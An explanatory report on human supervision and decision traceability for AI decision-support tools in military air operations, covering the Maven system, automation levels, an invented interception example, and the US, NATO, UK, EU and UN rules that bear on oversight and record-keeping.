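# Human supervision and decision traceability in AI decision support for military air operations

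## What the tools do and who decides in an air operation

A decision-support system is software that gives a human an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the human. Air forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives two examples of automated support that came well before AI: programs that help air defence operators detect objects in the sky, and a simple formula that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can still fly.

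Older decision support programs follow rules that a person wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. Many newer ones use machine learning. Engineers feed a program large numbers of labelled examples, and the program classifies a new object by how closely it matches them. The International Committee of the Red Cross discusses this difference in its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Rule-based programs are easier to predict and explain, but of little use where nobody can write the rules down. Machine-learning tools can handle more kinds of task, but their users find it harder to see how an output came about, and the tools are more likely to fail in ways that testing did not reveal.

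### Who runs an air operation

Planning happens in an air operations centre, the headquarters from which an air commander directs missions across a region. Staff there turn the commander's aims into an air tasking order, a document that assigns each unit its missions for a set period, usually 24 hours, and specifies the aircraft, timings and supporting tankers. In US practice, work on each day's order typically starts about three days ahead. A planner therefore has hours to weigh a machine's recommendation, and colleagues nearby can question it.

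Once aircraft are in the air, events depart from the order. A tanker may turn back with engine trouble, or a missile radar may switch on where the map showed none. Air battle managers respond to these changes from a ground control centre or aboard a radar aircraft. They watch tracks on their screens and direct fighters, tankers and drones by voice and data link. A track is the running record of one detected object's position, movement and presumed identity. Directing forces during an operation is called battle management, as distinct from planning the operation beforehand. Managers have minutes to make a decision, sometimes less.

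The crews carry out the mission. They know things that nobody on the ground does, such as what the other aircraft looks like from alongside, and they can abort the mission.

Australian and US doctrine both keep command at the centre and push execution outwards, so that crews and controllers who lose contact with headquarters can still act on what the commander wanted. How far they may go depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may use force and who has to agree first. Launching fighters, declaring an aircraft hostile and opening fire need separate permissions, and a commander can hand down one of them while keeping the others. In outline:

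| Who | What they decide | What usually needs a higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders and senior command | The aims, the rules of engagement, how much authority to pass down | |
| Air commander, in the operations centre | Which missions to fly; the air tasking order | Targets and actions that the rules reserve for a higher level |
| Air battle manager | Which aircraft go where as events change; often, whether to send fighters to investigate | Declaring an aircraft hostile, or permitting fire |
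| Crew | How to fly the mission; whether to break it off; self-defence | Opening fire where neither self-defence nor the mission's orders cover it |

The division of authority varies between countries, and between peace and war. In peacetime, a minister or a very senior officer often holds the authority to permit shooting down an aircraft over the country's own territory, while in open war a battle manager may hold it.

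### Three jobs for software

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) place decision support within the observe-orient-decide-act loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making. Software sorts raw reports and builds a coherent picture from them, which covers observing and orienting. It can then generate and rank options for the human who decides. Wood and colleagues object to the term "AI" because it covers programs so different that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. It therefore helps to consider each of the software's jobs separately.

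Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is, where it is and where it is going. The F-35 fighter does this on board with its own sensors. MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, draws on a much wider range of sources. According to Wood and colleagues, it takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models look for vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, and language models extract names, places and apparent intentions from text. Users can set triggers for alerts and ask questions in plain English. Much of this description comes from Palantir's marketing, which Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat without scrutiny.

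Assessing the situation means working out which objects in the fused picture are dangerous, to whom, and how soon. US Air Force Special Operations Command has used an AI tool for this since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Before that, according to the command's head, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret threat intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A team of nine built a process in which software converts the relevant data to a lower classification and delivers it in two or three seconds. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports Conley's testimony to a Senate committee, including his claim that the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days. The gain in speed is easy to believe, but the number of aircraft saved is harder to establish because it depends on a guess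 at how many the command would otherwise have lost. The claim also comes from the commander whose staff built the tool.

An assessment can arrive faster and still be wrong. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes between predictions that follow from physical laws and predictions about people. Software can project an aircraft's path two minutes ahead with some confidence, but the pilot's intentions are harder to predict. CSET counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no tool can remove.

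The remaining job is to propose courses of action, which are sequences of steps, with the aircraft and support they need, that would meet a commander's aim. The US Air Force has included tools for this in trials with battle managers. Maven is the most important system in daily use.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, and Google was among the first companies involved. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main supplier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). A five-year contract then gave thousands of users at five US combatant commands access to the system, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). NATO acquired it in March 2025. Il Foglio puts the Pentagon's allocation for Maven in 2027 at $2.3 billion.

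Maven takes in satellite images, drone footage and other sensor and intelligence feeds. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays BBC interviews with people who know the system, reports that analysts review the imagery in Maven and the data then pass to large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language). The models help identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a user can identify targets, weigh ways of responding and track the results on one screen. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and reports that its use is spreading to logistics, force readiness and budget data.

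Palantir does not make AI models itself, as its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). For some time Maven ran on Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

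Officials and users disagree about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved off it "months ago" and that users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a copy of a BBC report of 5 October, cites several insiders who said that the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Claude was still used in parts of the department that Michael did not count as Maven. By 11 October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar was also saying that the replacement was complete, and he claimed that it had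 no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

Sankar also gave the most complete list of current models, as of mid-October 2026. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines because the maker publishes the trained parameters. The list comes from a supplier describing its own product, but it fits with what Michael said about OpenAI and xAI.

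Michael said that the models have different strengths depending on the mission, which suggests that two officers on the same platform may get answers from different models. An investigator who wants to know why Maven flagged a building in August cannot assume that the model in use in October would flag it too.

### One aircraft, two reports

The following case is invented and much smaller in scale. A country keeps a pair of fighters on alert beside its defended airspace. A ground radar picks up an object 170 kilometres from the boundary, at 9,000 metres, flying towards it at about 830 kilometres an hour. At that speed it will cross in roughly twelve minutes. It does not answer the automatic radio query to which airliners reply with their identity. In the same minute, a coastal receiver that listens for aircraft transmissions detects a signal from a type of radar that military aircraft carry.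 The signal comes from about the same direction as the object, but the receiver cannot measure its distance.

A decision-support tool fuses both reports into a single track. It assesses the track as one unidentified aircraft, possibly military, approaching defended airspace. It recommends sending the two alert fighters to fly alongside the aircraft and identify it visually.

The air battle manager on duty has delegated authority to launch fighters to identify the aircraft. Only people higher in the chain of command can declare it hostile or let the fighters shoot. The manager can approve the launch, reject it, or first try something else, such as calling the aircraft on the emergency radio frequency or asking civil air traffic control about it.

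The tool has fused the radar contact and the radar signal into one aircraft, but they may come from two: an airliner with a dead transponder and a military aircraft much further out along the same line. Sending fighters to look would be sensible either way, but the crews would fly to the interception expecting a military aircraft. A recommendation can be sound and still pass on a wrong assessment to the people who act on it.

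### In the loop, on the loop

This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a human approves it. The fighters stay on the ground until the battle manager approves their launch, even if she is busy with something else.

With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising human stops it. The same tool might send the launch order by itself after thirty seconds unless the supervisor cancels it on her screen. If she is too busy to cancel, the fighters take off. The two designs can share the same sensors and software, but they differ in what happens when the human does nothing.

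Conley used this vocabulary when he told the senators that his command's intelligence tool put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". No weapon fires as a result, but moving top-secret material to a lower classification is still a decision, and the software does it in seconds while people supervise. An air force can therefore have humans in the loop for the launch and only on the loop for the information that leads to it. Engineers use finer categories, called levels of automation, but these two terms are enough to ask the basic question about any tool.

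### Where decision support shades into autonomy

Nadibaidze and colleagues use "autonomous weapon system" to mean a system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations have debated such weapons for years, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think the debate has drawn attention away from software used earlier in the process, which may matter more. In principle, the boundary between that software and autonomous weapons is clear. The battle manager's tool doesn't select targets for attack or control weapons, and according to the Pentagon, neither does Maven.

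In practice the boundary depends on what the human does with the output. The ICRC describes a "rubber stamp" trap, in which a chain of separate judgements, each once made by a person, is reduced to one output that the user can only accept or reject. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine did not flag, especially when the output fits what they expected. If the battle manager approves every launch that the tool recommends, the arrangement still meets the definition of human in the loop, but it works like an automated system in which her approval only adds a few seconds' delay.

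A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has happened, though. Suppose a tool makes a hundred recommendations, of which three are bad. One officer approves all hundred, and another rejects only the three bad ones. Their acceptance rates would look much alike on a monthly chart, but only the second officer is supervising the tool. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which recommendations were bad and check what each officer did with them.

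Large numbers of strikes make even the second officer's job harder. Sankar defended AI in targeting on television after a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had made the matter urgent. He said that preparing for 1,000 strikes in one day used to take fifty people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a forty-hour week, that cuts human work per strike from four hours to about fourteen seconds. Sankar was talking about planning, and he says the machine does not make the choice in targeting, so other people may well examine each strike afterwards. If they do not, each strike received at most fourteen seconds of human attention on average, and it is debatable whether the process still counts as decision support.

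Nadibaidze and colleagues also worry that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human's part in the decision, when in some reported uses it seems to have weakened it. Under the ICRC's test, which is more useful than either label, users must be able to scrutinise the information independently, with some understanding of the tool's limits in the situation, and must be free in practice to disregard its output.

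### Traces and answers

Only records can show whether a human used that freedom on a particular day. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, software, settings and people that produced it. The audit trail is the time-ordered record that makes this possible. For the unidentified aircraft, the trail would hold the radar report and the receiver report with their times, the version of the tool and the model inside it, the step at which the tool merged the two reports, what the battle manager's screen showed, and when she approved the launch. If the trail left out the merging step, it would show a military aircraft that may never have been there, without showing where that identification came from.

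Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. It requires traceability, but even a perfect log is not enough to establish it. The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal judgements about the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a program. It also concedes that the way these tools work may make that responsibility harder to enforce, above all in criminal cases. The battle manager can answer for launching the fighters, but she did not decide that two signals were one aircraft, and she may not have known that a person or program had decided it.

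## Finding out which rules apply

Whether anyone had to tell her about the merge, or keep a record of it, depends on which rules cover the tool. Treaties bind the states that join them, a defence ministry's directives bind its own staff, and doctrine describes good practice but usually lets officers depart from it. Much of the best-known writing on military AI is about weapons, and the battle manager's tool is not obviously a weapon.

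### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war place duties on people and have no article on software. The main duties are in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. If the target turns out to be civilian, they must call the attack off. When they joined the treaty, the UK and several other states declared that they read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

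The US signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

The duty to verify falls on the person who decides, and a confidence score on a screen does not fulfil it. If the battle manager's superiors were considering a shot in wartime, and a call to civil air traffic control could reveal that the aircraft was an airliner with a failed transponder, they would have to make that call while time allowed. The duty can also be a reason to use software. If a tool could show within seconds that a building is a school, leaving it switched off may be a failure to do what is feasible.

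Either way, the tool's output depends on the quality of its data. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports technology scholar Kevin Baker's view that old information led Maven to target the school in Minab, which was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, the key check was the age of a database entry.

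Sending fighters to look at an aircraft is not an attack, so the duty to verify a target does not yet apply when the manager approves the launch. A looser duty in the same article, to take constant care to spare civilians, covers military operations in general. In peacetime neither duty applies, and the main treaty is the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Under its Article 3 bis, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and an interception must not endanger the people on board. The tool's merging error could matter legally before anyone considers firing, because crews who expect a military aircraft may approach an airliner in a way that endangers its passengers.

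None of these treaties requires a record of what the software recommended. The protocol requires commanders to prevent and report violations, which is hard to do without records, but each state decides which records to keep.

### Whether the weapons review covers decision support

Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy.

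Lawyers disagree about whether those words cover decision support. On the narrow reading, they refer to things that injure, damage or disable, and a program that puts a symbol on a screen is closer to a map or a radio. Armies have always bought maps without legal review. Reviewing every planning program in an operations centre would also overwhelm the few people who do these reviews.

On the broad reading, a method of warfare is a way of fighting, and a tool that nominates or ranks targets can change how a force fights more than a new bomb fuse does. Such a tool may also contain legal judgements, such as how much evidence is enough to mark an object as military. An engineer may have set that threshold years earlier, and without a review, a lawyer may never see it.

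The broad reading is convincing for software whose output feeds directly into an attack, but weak for software that schedules tankers. The battle manager's tool falls between the two. It only recommends taking a look, but its label "possibly military" may reach whoever decides whether to shoot. Even under the broad reading, a single review at purchase would be of limited use for a platform like Maven, whose suppliers replaced the underlying models within months.

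Recent US practice leans towards the narrow reading. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but the coastal receiver in the example is also a passive sensor, and its report changed the aircraft's status from unidentified to possibly military.

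### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on human control over weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

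Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, notes that neither version explains what "appropriate levels" means. There is a practical case for leaving the term undefined, because a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to work and nobody can supervise it as closely as a planned air strike. But without a definition, an investigator could struggle to show that a particular level of judgement was too low.

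The directive permits autonomous weapon systems and does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most of these systems before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this approval if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems that a human supervises and can stop are exempt from the approval requirement.

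Several of its detailed requirements would suit the battle manager's tool. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that require new testing.

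However, the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so whether it applies depends more on where the software sits than on what it does. Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon system can use autonomy to identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and prioritise selected targets. Fusion software inside a missile battery would therefore fall under the directive. The same software probably would not if it ran in a control centre and a battle manager radioed the results to the crews. There is some room for argument, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services that make it self-sufficient. A tool connected directly to a launcher fits that definition more easily than one whose output a person passes on by voice.

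### The "traceable" principle

The department's AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted by memorandum in February 2020, apply to all of its AI capabilities, including software outside the directive. The directive repeats them as part of the rules for weapons, but for decision support their authority comes from the memorandum and the guidance that followed it.

One of the five principles is that AI should be "traceable". Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". This principle covers knowledge of the tool in general. Tracing a single decision back to its origins also requires records of that decision, such as what the battle manager's screen showed when she approved the launch.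 The tool's makers could satisfy the principle with excellent design documents without keeping such records.

The principle survived the Pentagon's change of direction in 2026, though in a weaker position. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the department's guidance in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October. GAO reports that the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in 2021 and added six "tenets" for carrying them out, under the name Responsible AI. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 pieces of work. The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 emphasised speed. Under it, Responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO does not report that the strategy withdrew the principles, and it still describes Responsible AI as the department's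 way of implementing them.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which carries less authority than a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, also describes GAO's survey of officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse these answers. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, so ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show that a project can go ahead without meeting the tenets.

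Somebody also has to turn a principle into requirements that a tester can check. The directive assigns this to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and the under secretary for research and engineering. The officer's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the services were meant to settle problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

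### Doctrine

An air force officer who wants something closer to daily work might turn to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). As doctrine, it guides officers but does not give them orders. It can still help an instructor design a course, or show an investigator what the service had told its people about AI by April 2025.

The joint doctrine on targeting carries more weight, but outsiders cannot read the current edition. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says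 the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two positions are compatible, since the passage on AI belongs to a new chapter about the future of targeting. But if a battle manager's tool started acting on its own in 2028, the battle manager could find that doctrine had already foreseen the change. The only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

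### The US rules in December 2026

Senator Joni Ernst raised the age of Directive 3000.09 at a hearing on 19 May 2026, telling Under Secretary Emil Michael that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and he wanted the policy to account for different levels of risk and to change more often. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. A revision along those lines could leave the directive's treatment of decision support unchanged.

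President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than starting again. The deadline fell on 3 September, but there is no public report that the Pentagon has issued the new text. The 2023 version is therefore the one to work from, with some caution, because the department revised its targeting doctrine without telling anyone outside.

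The memorandum covers more than weapons. It set the same 90-day deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and that policy could matter more to the battle manager than a new 3000.09. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule would help an investigator, because somebody in government should know when a model changed, but it does not require the unit using the tool to record which version it had on a given day. The memorandum also rescinds its 2024 predecessor and the guidance attached to it.

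Congress may settle part of this by statute. Senator Mark Kelly proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted it on 11 June and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the amendment would effectively override the president's order if it became law. Because the directive covers only weapon systems, the law would too, unless the final wording goes further.

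A separate provision on reporting AI incidents would affect record-keeping more directly, because a unit cannot report an incident properly without a record of what the tool did. Whether either provision became law is unconfirmed. Committee approval alone does not make a provision law; the provision must be part of an act that both chambers have passed and that has taken effect.

Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction on software has required teams that use AI in development to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, people must also review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for security or safety. The instruction would help an investigator who suspects that a coding assistant introduced the fault in the merging step.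 But it covers software development, so the records it requires would not show what the finished tool recommended to the battle manager, or why.

### NATO, the UK and the EU

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use with the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021 and kept them when they revised the strategy in 2024. Under "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The wording is close to the American principle and has the same limitation, since it concerns the application as a whole rather than a single recommendation. The principles cover decision support, including NATO's own version of Maven. They are political commitments, so an ally that neglects them does not violate a treaty.

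The UK has gone further by turning principles into instructions. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow, and it applies to AI across defence, whether or not a weapon is involved. Teams must assess and document a system's ethical risks, named people must take responsibility for the system throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. One of the underlying principles requires that the relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs to an appropriate degree, and that systems be designed to make this possible.

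If the battle manager were British, JSP 936 would be the closest thing to a binding rule for her tool. But it is internal policy, which the ministry can change and enforces on itself. Its documentation requirements also mostly concern how teams develop, assess and approve a system, rather than what the system records with each recommendation.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as ministries. The Act could apply to an air force's tool if the air force lent it to a police service for law enforcement.

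Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, those systems must record events automatically over their lifetime, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also design the systems so that human supervisors can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. These requirements will apply to high-risk civilian uses such as sorting job applications, but not to an air force's use of AI to sort aircraft. Military uses are excluded because of secrecy and the division of powers between the EU and its members, but neither is a reason for a defence ministry not to adopt similar rules.

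### UN and REAIM texts

Most UN negotiation on military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, but a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain, including decision support, throughout a system's life. The resolution does not bind states and sets no specific rule on supervision or logging.

REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, has produced more specific language. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for people to be able to understand, explain and trace what AI systems produce. A US-led political declaration, launched at the first summit in The Hague in 2023, also covers decision support. Endorsing states accept that they should train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, and that defence personnel should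 be able to audit a system's data and documentation. Neither text is legally binding or specifies what a log should contain.

### Requirements for supervision and records

The table assumes that the battle manager's tool is not part of a weapon system.

| Instrument | Does it bind, and whom? | Supervision | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, states party; customary law binds others to similar duties | Verify targets, take precautions, call off unlawful attacks; does not reach a launch to identify | No duty to record a recommendation |
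| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Yes, states party; its reach over decision support is in dispute | A legal check before use, with no duty to supervise afterwards | No set content |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, the US Department of Defense, but for weapon systems only | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", clear interfaces, trained operators; none of it reaches this tool | Auditable technology and data, for weapon systems only |
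| US AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Department policy for all its AI; weak enforcement outside weapons | Appropriate judgement and care | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents; no log of each decision |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes, US national security agencies | Systems that people can monitor and correct | Government must know of material changes by suppliers; a policy with reporting requirements was due in September |
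| Pentagon software instruction (2026) | Yes, the department's software teams | Human approval of critical AI-generated code | Models, versions and datasets used in development; nothing on operational use |
| Doctrine Note 25-1 (2025) | No | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| Kelly amendment | Not unless enacted | Would put Directive 3000.09 into law | As in the directive |
| AI incident-reporting provision | Not unless enacted | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
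| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment by allies | Clear human responsibility | Understandable and reviewable applications; no log of each decision |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, the UK Ministry of Defence, as internal policy | Named responsible people, appropriate understanding of outputs | Documented risks and approvals; less on individual recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not for exclusively military tools | None for this tool | None for this tool |
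| UN resolution (2024) | No | No specific measure | None |
| REAIM blueprint (2024) and political declaration (2023) | No | Understanding of outputs; training against automation bias | Traceable outputs and auditable documentation, with no set content |

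## Dividing the decisions between human and machine

None of these instruments specifies which steps a person must take and which the software may take alone, so an air force has to work that out for each tool. "Keep a human in the loop" is too general to settle this, because the battle manager's approval comes at the end of a series of choices, and software makes most of them.

### Four stages of work

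*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people share with machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A radar display that collects all its data automatically but leaves the operator to interpret it is highly automated at the first stage and hardly at all at the second.

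For the choosing stage they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own and informs the human afterwards or, at the top of the scale, not at all. The battle manager's tool is at level 5 if her approval sends the order to the alert crews, and at level 4 if she has to phone them herself.

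Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. One weakness of the scale is that it counts every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A tool that automatically fetched civil flight plans would give the battle manager more control, because she could compare the tool's assessment with them.

The model also includes criteria for choosing the degree of automation. Designers should first ask how automation will affect the people involved, including their workload, situation awareness and skills. They should then consider how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. On this basis, Parasuraman and colleagues were more willing to automate information gathering and analysis than risky decisions, provided that the automation was reliable. That condition matters in the running example because the tool goes wrong during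 analysis.

| Stage | Degree of automation | What the tool does | What people do | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High | Takes in the radar contact and the receiver's signal; discards weak returns | Engineers set the filters long before | Two reports, with no sign of what the filter discarded |
| Analysing | High | Merges the reports into one track and labels it "possibly military" | Nothing, unless somebody opens the track and separates the reports | One aircraft, apparently carrying a military radar |
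| Choosing | Medium | Compares responses and recommends sending the fighters | The battle manager approves, rejects or tries something else | A launch order |
| Acting | Low | Passes the order to the alert crews | The crews take off, fly the interception and break off if necessary | Crews who expect a military aircraft |

### What the final approval cannot reach

Before the battle manager sees a recommendation to launch, the tool has discarded some radar returns, merged two reports into one aircraft track, and narrowed several possible responses to one. She can refuse the launch, but the merged track will stay on the screen and may mislead the next officer who looks at it.

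The officer is also better placed to catch a bad option than to notice a missing one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a US experiment in which software chose aircraft and weapons to use against targets. It produced a course of action in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a human, but some of its plans would not have worked, such as one that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who described the results, concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that plans were viable. An officer who knows the weather can make that check, but if the software had left out the best plan because of an error in its stock records, the officer would have seen a list of workable plans and no sign that one was missing.

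The battle manager's tool could easily have such a gap. If it builds its options from a list of available aircraft, it will never propose phoning civil air traffic control, although a call takes a minute and might settle the matter.

Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, raises the same problem with filtering, which can exclude vital information, and asks who makes the selection. He also describes missile defences that can fire automatically once every subsystem signals green. People still make decisions in such a system, but they do so when they define what counts as green.

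Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human who is involved only at the end of the process gives only the appearance of meaningful control, and that focusing on this person draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. This criticism is too harsh for the launch decision, where the manager really can refuse, but it fairly describes her control over the air picture.

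### Approve, veto, sample or set limits

A person can supervise decisions by approving each output before it takes effect, vetoing it within a time limit, checking a sample afterwards, or setting limits beforehand within which the software acts alone. Scherrenburg holds that the threshold for handing a decision to a machine depends on the decision's impact at that moment. Potential harm matters, as do whether anyone can undo the result, how much time there is, and whether the human has information that the tool lacks.

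Human approval suits irreversible decisions that could do serious harm, such as opening fire. It requires both enough time and an approver who has, or can get, information that the tool lacks. An officer who sees only the tool's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it. Sending fighters to inspect an aircraft is less serious, because the crews can turn back, but a needless launch leaves nobody on alert for the next aircraft. The battle manager has minutes to spare and can call air traffic control, so approval makes sense here too.

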